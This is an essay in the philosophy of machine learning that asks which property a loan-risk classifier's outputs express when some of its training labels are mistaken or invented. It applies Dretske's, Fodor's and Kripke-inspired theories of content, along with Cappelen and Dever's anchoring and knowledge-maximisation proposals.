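# What a Classifier Refers To When Its Training Labels Are Wrong or Invented

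## The question and the basic terms

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and assigns the case to a category, or gives a probability that the case belongs to one. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants, and email providers use them to catch spam. Engineers usually train a classifier rather than write its rules by hand. People label a set of examples, and a computer program searches for a function whose outputs agree with the labels. Some of the labels are wrong, and sometimes the examples are invented, so there is no record to check their labels against. These defects raise a question that belongs partly to statistics and partly to the philosophy of language. When the classifier gives an output for a new case, which property of the case is that output about, and do the defects in the examples change the answer?

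### A classifier for loan applications

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever discuss a program called SmartCredit, which a bank uses to assess loan applicants. In the simplified version used here, the inputs are applicants' files, which list income, debts, employment and past addresses. A person, the hand-coder, reads each training file and marks it "high risk" or "low risk". The output is a number between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the probability that the applicant is high risk. The bank rejects everyone who scores above 0.5.

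The target property is the property that the makers want the classifier to detect. Here it is likelihood of defaulting on the loan. This is a choice, since a bank might equally care about late payment or how much it would lose. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach, who trace many failures of fairness and validity to a mismatch between a concept such as "risk" and whatever stands in for it in the data.

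This kind of training is called supervised learning, and Rothschild (2026) outlines it in *The New Associationism*. It begins with labelled cases, each consisting of a file and its label. A loss function then scores every output by its distance from the label. If 1 stands for "high risk" and 0 for "low risk", and the loss is the squared difference, then an output of 0.8 on a file marked "high risk" has a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while an output of 0.2 has a loss of 0.64. The function being trained contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose initial settings are useless for the task. The training program works out which small change to the parameters would most reduce the loss, makes the change, and repeats this many times. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent. When it ends, the bank applies the trained function to unlabelled files.

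The same thing can be put in symbols, as the review *Machine Learning* (2025) does. The training data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a file and yᵢ its label. The engineers fix a family of functions and a loss L, and the best function f in the family is the one with the lowest expected loss over the whole distribution from which the pairs come. (Statisticians call this expected loss the "risk" of f, which has nothing to do with the risk that an applicant poses.) Nobody has the whole distribution, so training works on the average over the pairs in hand:

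(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The y in this formula is the mark on the file, and the formula doesn't include the target property. Rothschild points out that the process is the same whether the labels come from people, a program or the system's own intermediate predictions. So a label that the hand-coder wrote by accident enters the sum in the same way as one they wrote after an hour's study.

Machine learning researchers nonetheless tend to call the labels "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is the product of decisions that could have been different, and their examples show how a label can differ from what its name suggests. One catalogue of Martian craters counted an impact as "fresh" only if the images included one from before it and one from after. It therefore probably labelled some fresh craters "not fresh" because they had no earlier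 image. A widely used dataset of mushrooms has two labels, "edible" and "poisonous", drawn from a field guide. Its compilers also labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous", and no record survives of which ones those were. In that dataset, "poisonous" therefore marks the property of being poisonous or of unknown edibility, which is a disjunctive property, one of the form "F or G".

### What the outputs follow and what they are about

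Two questions about the loan classifier are easy to confuse. The statistical question is which property the outputs follow across files in general, not only those in the training set. This is the tracked property. Anyone with access to the function can investigate this question, for example by giving the function pairs of files that differ in a single entry and comparing the outputs. The semantic question is which property the output stands for, so that the output is correct if the applicant has the property and mistaken if not. This is the expressed property. Experiments on the function also bear on the semantic question, but they do not answer it alone. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report the usual view among philosophers that tracking a feature of the world is not enough for a state to represent it. Correlations are common, and one state correlates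 with many things at once.

It helps to distinguish the number from what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) uses the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the internal state or signal that carries a content, and "content" for the condition that it represents. In the paper's example, someone who knows everything about the vehicle can still ask what makes it represent cats rather than dogs, or cats rather than cat-shaped things. The same question applies to the 0.8 on an applicant's file.

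Suppose one applicant is a bridge engineer who has moved house four times in three years because her employer sends her from site to site. Her salary is secure, she has no debts, and she is very unlikely to default. The classifier gives her file 0.8, and the bank turns her down. Suppose also that thorough testing has shown that the classifier gives a high number to any file with more than three moves in three years, whatever else is in it.

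Has the classifier made a mistake about her? If its output is about being likely to default, yes. If the output is about having moved more than three times in three years, no, because she has. It might instead be about what this bank's hand-coder would write on the file, and then the answer turns on the hand-coder's habits: a coder who distrusts frequent movers would have marked her "high risk", and the output would again be correct. The engineer, her file and the function are the same in all three cases. Only the expressed property varies, and until it has a value there is no saying whether anything went wrong. (Strictly, a probability of 0.8 leaves room for her not being high risk, so a single applicant cannot show the number itself to be false. What can be mistaken about a single applicant is the verdict that the bank's cut-off makes of the number.)

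Cappelen and Dever discuss a neural network for recognising stop signs. They argue that an output counts as a misclassification only if the network really is a stop sign detector, and that two networks with the same training data may detect different properties.

A tool can fail its owner's purpose without giving a false reading. Someone who buys bathroom scales to monitor their health may get an alarming figure because they have put on muscle. The figure is a poor guide to their health, but it is correct because the scales measure weight. Similarly, a classifier fails a bank that wants to know who will default if its score leads the bank to reject someone who would not. A banker may consider that enough to call the score an error. But calling the engineer's 0.8 false, and not merely unhelpful, assumes that the output expresses the bank's target property, and that assumption needs an argument.

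The opposite shortcut, letting the expressed property be whatever the outputs track, would mean that the classifier could never be wrong about anyone. Some property always fits the outputs perfectly, even if it is only the property of having a file that this function scores above 0.5. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation among the conditions for representing at all, and theories that tie the content of a state to its causes have long had trouble meeting this condition.

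### Predicates that agree on the training files

The extension of a predicate is the set of things to which it applies. The predicates "has moved more than three times in three years" and "is likely to default" would have the same extension within the bank's training set if they applied to exactly the same applicants in it. They would still name different properties, since the engineer has one and lacks the other.

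The descriptions "earns less than 24,000 a year" and "earns, on average over the year, less than 2,000 a month" also agree on every training file, but for a different reason. They name the same property in two ways, so no applicant, actual or imaginary, could fit one description but not the other. Which of the two the classifier tracks is therefore only a question about wording.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear. The translator therefore can't use sightings to choose between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", although a rabbit is not an ear. Agreement on every case doesn't guarantee that two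 terms refer to the same thing, and agreement on only the training cases guarantees even less.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

Before anyone ran the engineer's file, the bank could not tell from the training set alone whether its classifier followed frequent moves or likely default. This is underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several answers and is not enough to show which is right. It is a limit on what the people asking know, and more evidence can often remove it. Here, the bank can test the classifier on files that have one property but not the other. The mushroom data are harder to resolve. The compilers either knew that a given mushroom marked "poisonous" was poisonous or they did not, but the dataset no longer shows which.

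Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that there is no fact to find. Suppose someone knew the classifier's output for every possible file, its full training history, what the hand-coder had in mind and how the bank uses the numbers. If two candidates for the expressed property still remained, and nothing in the world favoured either, further enquiry would be pointless.

Quine held that translation is in this position. Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had shown only underdetermination, since physical theories also go beyond the evidence and nobody concludes that there is no fact about tables and trees. Quine replied that the two cases are parallel only up to a point. Once we adopt a theory of nature, it settles the facts about tables and trees, but rival translations remain even after we have adopted the whole theory. Since Quine thought that the physical facts fix all the facts, he concluded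 that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

The argument depends heavily on that premise about physical facts. Much of the resistance to it, including John Searle's, comes from the thought that speakers simply know what they mean by their own words. Even if this objection works for human speakers, it is hard to apply to a loan classifier, because nobody supposes that a classifier knows what its numbers mean. The hand-coder does know what they meant by "high risk", but whether the output inherits that meaning is part of the dispute. Quine himself grew more cautious about the thesis that whole sentences have rival translations which differ in their overall import, and came to call it a "conjecture", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*. One can use his distinction without accepting that thesis.

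The target property itself can also be indeterminate. *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (2026) holds that in many real tasks the "true target" may be ambiguous, subjective or even undefinable, and Chew and colleagues build separate statistical models for tasks with one shared truth and tasks where the true label varies between annotators. If two careful hand-coders disagree about a self-employed applicant with an uneven income, one of them may have made a mistake, or "high risk" may have no settled boundary at that point. This doubt about whether the applicant has the property is separate from doubt about which property the output expresses, which can arise even when every candidate property is as precise as having moved house more than three times.

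### Three ways for the training set to cause trouble

A label is mistaken when the hand-coder writes "high risk" on the file of someone who is not likely to default, or the reverse. Chew and colleagues distinguish mistakes caused by an ambiguous case, a coder's standing bias, and a temporary state such as fatigue. A case is invented when someone makes up a file to fill out the training set, so there is no real borrower whose repayments could confirm the label. Cappelen and Dever describe loan files with both defects. A proxy is a property that agrees with the target property on all or nearly all of the training files but differs from it elsewhere. Frequent moves, for example, could be a proxy for likely default even if every file were real and correctly labeled.

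## The disjunction problem, or how a detector can be wrong

Causal theories of content start from the idea that perhaps a thought is about horses because horses cause thoughts of that type, just as smoke is a sign of fire because fire causes smoke. Philosophers developed this idea for minds, but it also suits classifiers, since the contents of a file cause the classifier's output. Jerry Fodor argued in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) that such theories have trouble explaining how anything could be false.

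### How error disappears

On the simplest causal theory, an internal state means whatever reliably causes it. Horses cause the state that a person goes into on judging that something is a horse, so that state means "horse". One dark night, a cow causes it too. We would naturally say that the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. But cows on dark nights are now among the causes of the state, so on this theory it means "horse or cow on a dark night". The state is then true of the cow, which implies that the person made no mistake.

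Boghossian makes the general point in *Naturalizing Content* that applying a symbol falsely means applying it to something outside its extension, but the theory puts everything that can cause the symbol inside its extension. The disjunction problem is that each apparent error then only adds another alternative, joined by "or", to the symbol's meaning. To solve it, a theory needs a reason for choosing "horse" over the longer alternatives, and the reason can't rely on what the symbol means, because that is what the theory is supposed to explain.

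*Covariance II*, a book chapter on Fodor's theory, rejects the reply that the cow was a fluke. It argues that a fuller description of the circumstances will always turn the fluke into a regularity, and that some errors are regular anyway, as when someone takes shrews for mice every time. The reply also fails for a loan classifier. A trained function gives the same file the same number whenever the bank runs it, so the bridge engineer's 0.8 is as regular as any other output.

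Many philosophers have therefore tried to restrict which causes count. *A Problem for Information Theoretic Semantics* (Zalabardo 1995) gives the common pattern, in which a state expresses the property P if it is a law that things with P cause the state under conditions C. If C includes good light, a cow mistaken for a horse in the dark doesn't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out two objections from Fodor. First, the state might mean "horse in good light" instead of "horse". Second, even if it means "horse" in good light, we still need to explain why it keeps that meaning after dark and doesn't switch to "horse or cow".

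### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske's answer was that the conditions that matter are those of learning. He developed it in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), and Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave a short version. It begins with a strict definition of information. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1

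and the probability given k alone is less than 1, where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the reading makes it certain that there is some. The connection must also be lawful. Two telephones that always ring together by pure coincidence carry no information about each other's callers.

Information in this sense is never false, but learning makes error possible. An adult teaches a child what a bird is by showing the child birds and other things and giving feedback, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. That structure now has the function of carrying this information, much as blue ink on a map has the function of marking water even where the map-maker has put it in the wrong place. If the child then sees an airplane and says "bird", the structure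 is active without carrying that information, but it still means "bird", so the child is wrong.

The parallel with training and deployment is close. The labelled files are the examples, the loss supplies the feedback, and learning ends when the engineers stop adjusting the parameters. A later applicant who gets a high score without being high risk corresponds to the airplane.

Dretske also considered properties that always occur together during learning. Everything that a child learns to call "water" contains oxygen atoms, yet the child doesn't acquire the concept of having oxygen atoms. His explanation was that the features that actually cause the child's response fix the concept, and oxygen isn't one of them, as one could show by offering the child samples of rust or air. The bank's classifier responds only to frequent moves, so Dretske's test favours "has moved more than three times in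 three years", and the engineer's 0.8 is correct. The learning period allows for errors, but they may not be the errors that the bank cares about.

The rust test also raises a problem for the airplane case. If rust had set off the "water" response, Dretske would presumably have concluded that the child's concept was wider than water. The airplane did set off the "bird" response, so by the same reasoning the child's concept should be "bird or airplane". His only reason for treating the two cases differently is that the airplane came after the lessons, so his argument depends heavily on the distinction between learning and what follows it.

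### Where learning stops

Fodor objected that there is no principled place to draw this line, because children use words both rightly and wrongly for years while adults keep correcting them. The objection is much weaker against a classifier, whose training program stops at a recorded moment. If the bank trains once and leaves the parameters alone, the boundary is sharp enough for Dretske's account. Some of the vagueness returns if the bank retrains every month, since the engineer's file may then appear in the next training set with a corrected label.

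A sharp boundary doesn't help with Fodor's other objection, which concerns what would have happened during learning. Suppose a pupil finishes learning to recognise dogs and then meets a fox, which sets off the dog state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same fox would have set it off just before the lessons ended, so we could equally say that the pupil learned "dog or fox". Likewise, the loan classifier gave the engineer's file 0.8 on the first day of deployment, and would have given it the same score on the last day of training.

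A defender of Dretske can reply that feedback would have corrected these errors. If the fox had appeared in the lesson, the teacher would have said "no" and the pupil would have changed. If the engineer's file had been in the training set with the label "low risk", training would have lowered the output. This is a fair point about supervised learning, but it makes the meaning depend on what the teacher would have said. A hand-coder who distrusts frequent movers would have labelled the engineer's file "high risk", and the defender can't call that coder mistaken without already knowing that the lesson was about likely default.

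Fodor suspected that the learning-period account depended on what the teacher meant to teach, which a theory of how thoughts first get their meaning cannot assume. This objection is weaker for a classifier, because an artefact can get its meaning from people, as the percent sign and the blue ink on a map do. But then the coder's intentions fix the content, and the learning period matters little.

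### A mistake inside the lesson

The fox and the airplane appear after the lessons, but errors can also occur during training. Suppose the hand-coder mistakenly marks the file of a retired teacher with a steady pension and no debts "high risk", and the file is in the training set. This is like the adult in Dretske's story pointing at a fox and saying "dog". Training then reduces the loss by raising the output for her file.

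This case is worse for Dretske than the classic ones. On his account, an error is a departure from what the state came to indicate during learning. If the output came to respond during learning both to likely defaulters and to the retired teacher's file, then it indicates "high risk or has the retired teacher's file", and a high number for her is true. The coder made a mistake, since "high risk" is an English phrase and is false of her. But Dretske's theory gives no way to count the classifier's output as repeating that mistake.

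Dretske could refuse to count her file by arguing that a proper learning situation contains no mistakes. The chapter on Dretske that follows *Covariance II* in the same book considers a similar move, counting as learning only those situations in which a perfect indicator develops, and warns that there may be no such situations. That danger is easy to see with large training sets. Excluding files this way is also circular, because deciding which ones to leave out requires knowing what the labels should have been, and therefore which property the lesson was about.

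Dretske could instead accept a slightly less than perfect connection, but his own reasons for insisting on a probability of 1 count against this. One is that information should survive being passed along a chain, and a classifier trained on labels is such a chain. Suppose 91% of applicants with high outputs would get the label "high risk", and 91% of applicants with that label are likely to default. Even if the coder's mistakes are spread evenly, the share of likely defaulters among applicants with high outputs may be as low as 83%. With a threshold of 90%, each link would carry the information but the whole chain would not. Dretske also said that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary.

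Other causal theories tolerate noise. Robert Rupert's "best test" theory (1999), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, says that a term refers to the natural kind whose members trigger it in the highest proportion of encounters. A kind that triggers the term in three encounters out of three beats one that triggers it in four out of six. By this measure a memorised file beats likely defaulters, because it gets a high number every time and they get one only most of the time. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds, such as water or dogs, would exclude the file, but it would surely exclude likely defaulters too.

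Dretske's best reply, suggested by his rust test, is probably to ignore the label and look at what the trained function responds to. If the function never learned to give the retired teacher a high number, the slip didn't change its responses, and her file isn't part of the content. The answer then depends on whether the network memorised her label, which large networks can do. The reply doesn't help with a coder who marks every frequent mover "high risk", because the function will learn that pattern too.

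### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, doesn't use a learning period. A cow on a dark night causes the horse state only because horses do, since it gets in by looking like a horse. Horses don't depend on cows in the same way. Fodor took this one-way dependence to be the mark of a false link. In his theory, a symbol "X" means X if three conditions hold:

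1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else, Y, also causes "X"s, it does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at the time in question, and not just as a matter of history.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Boghossian restates the theory in terms of possible worlds: there must be a world where only horses cause the state, and it must be closer to ours than any world where other things cause it and horses don't.

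Suppose the network gives high scores to files with large debts and unsteady incomes, and has also memorised the combination of entries in the retired teacher's file, using parameters that do little else. An engineer could in principle disable the general response and leave the memorised one, so that she would still score 0.9 while the heavy debtors scored low. The link between her file and the output therefore doesn't depend on the general link. The second condition fails, and Fodor's theory no longer supports the conclusion that the output means "high risk" and is false of her.

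*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* makes the same kind of objection to the theory as an account of human thought. The law that supposedly fixes content generally relies on part of a mechanism that the other laws don't share, so removing that part would leave the other laws intact. Adams and Aizawa had earlier pointed out that a drug or a microelectrode might trigger a brain state without dogs or horses being involved. Memorisation is somewhat similar, because training can make a particular input trigger a label independently of how the classifier detects the labelled category.

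The network receives only a set of entries about the retired teacher, and anyone else with the same entries would get the same number. Fodor therefore cannot dismiss the link to her on the ground that laws connect properties, not individuals. He also cannot argue that the network would never have learned her label if the bank had not set out to detect risky borrowers, because that is a historical dependence, which his third condition excludes.

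A better defence is that real networks seldom keep two responses wholly separate. For instance, both responses feed the same final output, so disabling that output would remove both. But this alone doesn't give Fodor the one-way dependence he needs, as *Covariance II* shows with mice and shrews. Both animals trigger the "mouse" state by looking mousey, so cutting the link between mousey looks and the state stops both from triggering it, and the dependence runs both ways. To make it one-way, we have to imagine one cut when asking about mice and a different cut when asking about shrews.

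A memorised response built on the general one would help Fodor. The network might, for example, add a small correction to the retired teacher's ordinary score, so that the total passes 0.5 only with the general response's contribution. Removing the general response would then bring her score below 0.5, while removing the correction would leave the debtors' scores unchanged. Engineers could find out which arrangement a given network has by disabling parts of it. The argument from memorised labels therefore shows that Fodor's condition can fail, and how often it does is an empirical matter. Its failure doesn't prove the disjunctive reading, because Fodor offered only a sufficient condition for meaning. Where the condition isn't met, his theory may not imply anything about what the response means.

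The bridge engineer raises a different difficulty, which arises even when no label is wrong. In her bank's classifier, likely defaulters get high numbers only because they tend to move often. If they stopped moving, frequent movers would still get high numbers. The link between defaulting and high numbers therefore depends on the link between moving and high numbers, but not the reverse, so the content comes out as "moves often" instead of what the bank intended. In the human version of this difficulty, a thought about a cow may turn out to be about the image on the retina. Fodor replied, as Boghossian reports, that almost any glimpse or sound can make a suitably informed person think of a cow, so there is no definite list of intermediate causes for the thought to be about. A loan classifier that reads a fixed form does have a definite list, so Fodor's reply is much harder to apply to it.

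### Correlated activations

Machine learning researchers have begun to encounter the problem in their own field. In July 2026 Landau and Keren used it to argue against the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that large networks come to represent things in similar ways because they are all approximating the structure of one reality. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing networks' internal activations. For each network, researchers measure how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. Two networks are aligned to the extent that these similarities match.

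Landau and Keren object that this kind of agreement can't determine content, because an activation also correlates with intermediate causes, background conditions and the cases we want to call errors. For example, if two loan classifiers trained on the same files both memorised the retired teacher's label, both might group her with the heavy debtors. Their alignment would increase, but that wouldn't show whether either was wrong about her.

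They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and properties grows as models get larger. When they controlled for this, many of the reported alignments disappeared, although some more local ones remained. Landau and Keren take the result to show that the philosophical worry has practical consequences, but the link seems looser than that. Better statistics can remove chance correlations, but Dretske had already excluded coincidences by requiring a lawful connection, and he still faced the disjunction problem, because a cow on a dark night is a lawful cause of the horse state. So the argument against reading content off correlations would still hold even if every correlation in the data were genuine.

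As a remedy, they suggest studying what an internal state does, including which later parts of the system use it and how it contributes to success at a task. This follows teleosemantics, the family of theories that tie content to function.

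## Cappelen and Dever's account of reference through training

Dretske and Fodor both tried to explain a state's content by what triggers it, and neither had a secure way to count a high score for the retired teacher as a mistake. Names seem to work differently. Someone who believes that Aristotle was a Roman general is wrong, but the belief is still about Aristotle, because they picked up his name from people who were talking about him. In chapter 5 of *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever try to extend this idea to classifiers. They suggest that if SmartCredit's output is about being high risk, its training history explains why.

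### From baptism to anchoring

The idea comes from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. He proposed instead that someone first gives the name to a person or thing, in what he called an initial baptism. Other people then learn the name, intending to use it for whatever their source used it for, and pass it on. A speaker who learned the name "Aristotle" through such a chain refers to Aristotle even if most of what they believe about him is false.

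Kripke gave a similar account of words for kinds. People introduce "gold" for the substance that makes up certain samples, or almost all of them. If one of the samples is really iron pyrites, "gold" still means gold, not "gold or pyrites". A theory of training could likewise treat a wrongly labelled file as just a bad sample.

But a neural network doesn't go through anything much like a baptism. Training is a long series of small changes to parameters, and nobody points at an applicant and announces what a high number will stand for. The chain is also hard to find, because a person who learns "Aristotle" continues it by intending to use the name as others do, and a loan classifier has no intentions. Mścisławski (2022), in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a review of the book, lists these among the main difficulties for a Kripkean account of AI.

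In response, Cappelen and Dever "de-anthropocentrize" the theory. They keep Kripke's externalism, the view that content depends partly on facts outside the system, and replace the parts that fit only human beings. A baptism connects a word to something in the world, but perhaps something other than a ceremony can make that connection. They propose that, for a classifier, scoring its outputs against the hand-coder's labels anchors the output to a property. Anchoring doesn't seem to require the perfect indicator that Dretske required, so a classifier could refer to a property that it detects badly.

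Ostertag (2025) cites the chapter in *LMs and Externalism* but sets aside the "thorny question" of what it could mean for an AI tool to engage in a practice. Anchoring may avoid part of this question, since the people who label files and set up the scoring have the practice, and the network only has to be what they score. But this doesn't settle which property their practice attaches to the output.

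### Pat's two training sets

In the first of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a hand-coder called Pat labels thousands of real files and gets nearly all of them right, but wrongly marks three people, A, B and C, as high risk. The engineers train the network on the whole set. Its output might then express either "high risk" or the disjunctive property "high risk or one of A, B and C". If A applies for a loan and gets a high score, the output is false on the first reading and true on the second.

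In the second case, Pat adds made-up files for applicants who don't exist and marks them the same way as the real ones. The output might still express "high risk", a property of real borrowers. But some of the cases that anchored it were never borrowers, so it might instead express something that real and invented applicants can share, such as fitting Pat's idea of a risky person.

Printing English words next to the score wouldn't settle what the classifier refers to in either case. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, point out that a system can output the text "Lucie is high risk" without meaning that Lucie is high risk. We would need a further argument to show that its words have their usual meaning.

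*Making AI Intelligible* raises the questions about Pat but leaves them open. This fits Nikhil Mahant's review, which describes the book as making high-level observations about the framework for a theory of AI content. The book does offer two ways of understanding what the labels anchor the output to, and we can apply both to Pat's files.

### What the labelled cases share

On the shared-property reading, the output expresses the property that all the examples with the same label actually share. An advantage of this reading is that nobody needs to know what Pat was thinking. In the first case, though, it rules out the answer the bank wants. A, B and C are marked "high risk" but are not high risk, so the files with that label don't all share the property of being high risk. They share the property of being either high risk or one of A, B and C.

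The files marked "high risk" share many other properties too. For any 20 applicants outside the training set, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to decide which of them to group with those files, and all of these groupings agree with Pat's labels. If every grouping corresponds to a property, the files share over a million properties that differ in which of those 20 people have them. Philosophers call a version of this the "qua problem" for Kripke's theory. Someone who points at a tiger and names its kind is also pointing at a mammal and an animal. The shared-property reading therefore rules out "high risk" but doesn't determine which of the alternatives is correct.

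A natural repair is to borrow Kripke's "almost all" and ask only for a property that nearly all the files share. That readmits "high risk". It also readmits a great deal else. Suppose there are 4,000 files and the reading tolerates up to three exceptions. The number of ways to sort the files that differ from Pat's in at most three places is

1 + 4,000 + 7,998,000 + 10,658,668,000

or about 10.7 billion. The correct sorting is one of them, but so is Pat's own, and Pat's fits the labels better.

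"Gold" avoids this problem because the genuine samples share an atomic structure that explains why they look and behave alike, and pyrites lacks that structure. Likely defaulters have no comparable structure. One gambles, another works in a failing industry, and a third has guaranteed her brother's debts. The labelled files alone are not enough to settle what the classifier refers to. A preference for simple properties might help, as atomic structure does for gold, and Cappelen and Dever also look to the scoring function.

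Invented applicants cause a different difficulty. A made-up person can't default and, strictly speaking, has no income or debts, only a file that lists them. The most obvious thing such a person shares with a real borrower is the contents of the form. The shared-property reading therefore makes it more likely that the classifier's output expresses a property of forms rather than of borrowers. If so, the bridge engineer's 0.8 may well be correct, since her form does list four moves.

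A conditional property might cover both, namely that anyone who fitted this file would be likely to default. This works for an invented waiter with large debts, because real people much like him exist. But Pat might invent someone with a surgeon's salary, eleven addresses in a year and no bank account. If nobody has ever fitted that description, it is unclear what would make the conditional true or false.

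### What the coder meant

The coder's-intention reading gives a better answer about A, B and C than Dretske's account, which could not establish that they are misclassified. Pat meant the label to mark people who are high risk, so the output expresses that property. The three labels are mistakes by Pat's own standard, and a classifier that learns them will make the same mistakes.

But large training sets usually have several coders, who may mean different things by the same label. One might use "high risk" for people likely to miss a payment, another for people likely to stop paying altogether. An applicant who often pays a week late but always pays is high risk only in the first sense. The training program adds up the losses on both coders' files without tracking who wrote which label, so it doesn't select one intention over the other. It is hard to justify letting the majority's intention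 decide, though that rule would be easy to define, because one coder's absence could then change what the output means.

Even a single coder's intention may be too vague to settle what the output means. Pat might never have considered whether someone with a 15% chance of defaulting is high risk. If so, there may be no fact about whether "high risk", as Pat meant it, covers such a person, and no fact for the output to inherit. Or Pat may be following an instruction sheet and intend only to mark whatever the bank calls high risk. The question then becomes what the person who wrote the sheet meant.

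A possible answer is to look beyond the coders to the wider project. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's outputs can have meaning and truth-value because of its programmers' design intentions, even though the model's use of names isn't connected to human chains of communication. An earlier version, *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025), adds that intentions spread across a society can secure reference even when no individual consciously has them in mind. It draws on John Searle's idea of collective intentions, and on Margaret Gilbert's and Michael Bratman's accounts of how people commit themselves to doing something together. Similarly, a bank could intend its classifier to detect likely default even if no coder thought in those terms. This helps when the coders are vague, but it helps less when the bank's departments want different things, because they may then have no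 shared intention.

The coder's-intention reading also risks making reference too easy. Suppose a software fault shuffles Pat's labels, so each one ends up on a random file. Pat still meant them to mark high-risk people, so on this reading the output still expresses "high risk", even though the network has learned nothing about risk. Kripke's baptisms also involved an intention, but the baptism of "gold" involved contact with actual gold as well.

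The invented applicants show the same weakness. On this reading, they are easy to explain at first, because Pat means them as illustrations of high risk, much as a medical textbook might include the sentence "a patient with influenza comes to the clinic" and list some symptoms. That patient has no records that could show she really had a cold. But if Pat invented every file without ever having seen a real one, the output would still express "high risk", and Pat's intention alone would have to connect it to real borrowers. Training would then do little to anchor the output to the world.

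### Choosing the theory that gives the most knowledge

To choose between such readings, Cappelen and Dever ask what makes a metasemantics right. A metasemantics is a theory of what gives a word or an output its content, such as Kripke's theory of names. In their 2024 paper, they ask why the causal chain fixes what "Aristotle" refers to, rather than the descriptions that speakers have in mind. One possible answer is that we use names to collect and pass on information about distant things that we know imperfectly, and that causal chains let names do this better than descriptions would. They call such an answer a meta-metasemantics, because it explains why a particular metasemantics is right.

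The principle in Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book has its roots in Donald Davidson's principle of charity. *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* (2025) quotes Davidson as writing that he could interpret someone's words correctly only by putting the two of them largely in agreement. Timothy Williamson later proposed maximising knowledge instead of agreement, so that the right interpretation of a speaker is, roughly, the one on which the speaker knows most. That can't be applied directly to a loan classifier, which presumably knows nothing, so Cappelen and Dever count the knowledge of the people who read its outputs. Their principle, interpreter-centred knowledge maximisation, is to choose the metasemantics that gives those people the most knowledge.

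Cappelen and Dever apply this principle in detail only to the choice between scoring functions, but it would also bear on Pat's first case. Counting true outputs favours the disjunctive property, because the high scores for A, B and C are then true as well. But the principle counts knowledge, which requires more than a true output. The bank's staff have never heard of Pat's mistakes, so when they see a high score, they believe that the applicant is high risk. It doesn't occur to them that the applicant might merely be one of A, B and C, and they can't learn from the score something they would never take it to mean. This is a fairly good reason to prefer "high risk".

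It is weaker if somebody tells the staff about the three labels. They could then read a high score as the disjunctive claim, check the applicant's name, and conclude that anyone other than A, B or C is high risk. Both contents would give them almost the same knowledge, so the tie-breaker would not decide between the two contents. In practice, a bank that knew about the mistakes would correct the labels.

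For the invented applicants, the principle seems to count against interpreting the score as being about paperwork. The staff already have the form, so they would learn very little from a score that only reflected what was on it. They could learn something new from a score about likely default if it was reliable enough, which depends on how the invented files affected the learned function.

To see why this proviso matters, suppose that 1,000 real applicants get high scores and 800 of them are likely to default. If the output expresses "likely to default", the staff gain 800 true beliefs and 200 false ones. If the true beliefs count as knowledge even though one score in five is misleading, there is a strong case for "likely to default". If they don't, this reading gives the bank no knowledge from the scores alone, so it has no advantage over rival readings. *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*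 notes that some earlier criticism of knowledge maximisation (McGlynn 2012) was partly about whether a person's beliefs in certain cases are knowledge. It sets the issue aside by stipulating what the people in its examples know, which nobody can do for a real bank.

### Whose purposes count

How much an output teaches people depends on what they want to find out. In chapter 6, on names, Cappelen and Dever accept that what an AI system's outputs are about varies with the interpreter's aims. Mścisławski also notes the question this raises in the book of whether the aim is to maximise general knowledge or knowledge of a specific matter.

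Two banks could buy copies of the same trained network, one to learn who will pay late and the other to learn who will never pay. An applicant who always pays a week late gives both banks the same file and gets a score of 0.8 from each. If each bank's aims determine what its scores mean, her score may be true at the first bank and false at the second. More worryingly, a bank facing complaints about false scores might be able to make them true by announcing that it had wanted to know something else.

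What an instrument measures can depend on its purpose, and this is harmless when the quantity itself is still a matter of fact. An aneroid barometer contains a small sealed capsule that expands when the air pressure falls. With one dial it measures pressure, and with a different dial it measures altitude. If the pressure falls because a storm is coming, the barometer is right and the altimeter is wrong about the height, although their capsules have behaved identically.

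People cannot give a classifier's outputs any content they like, because they must gain knowledge from those outputs. For example, a bank could not make its scores be about kindness by taking an interest in kind people, unless the scores were a reliable guide to kindness.

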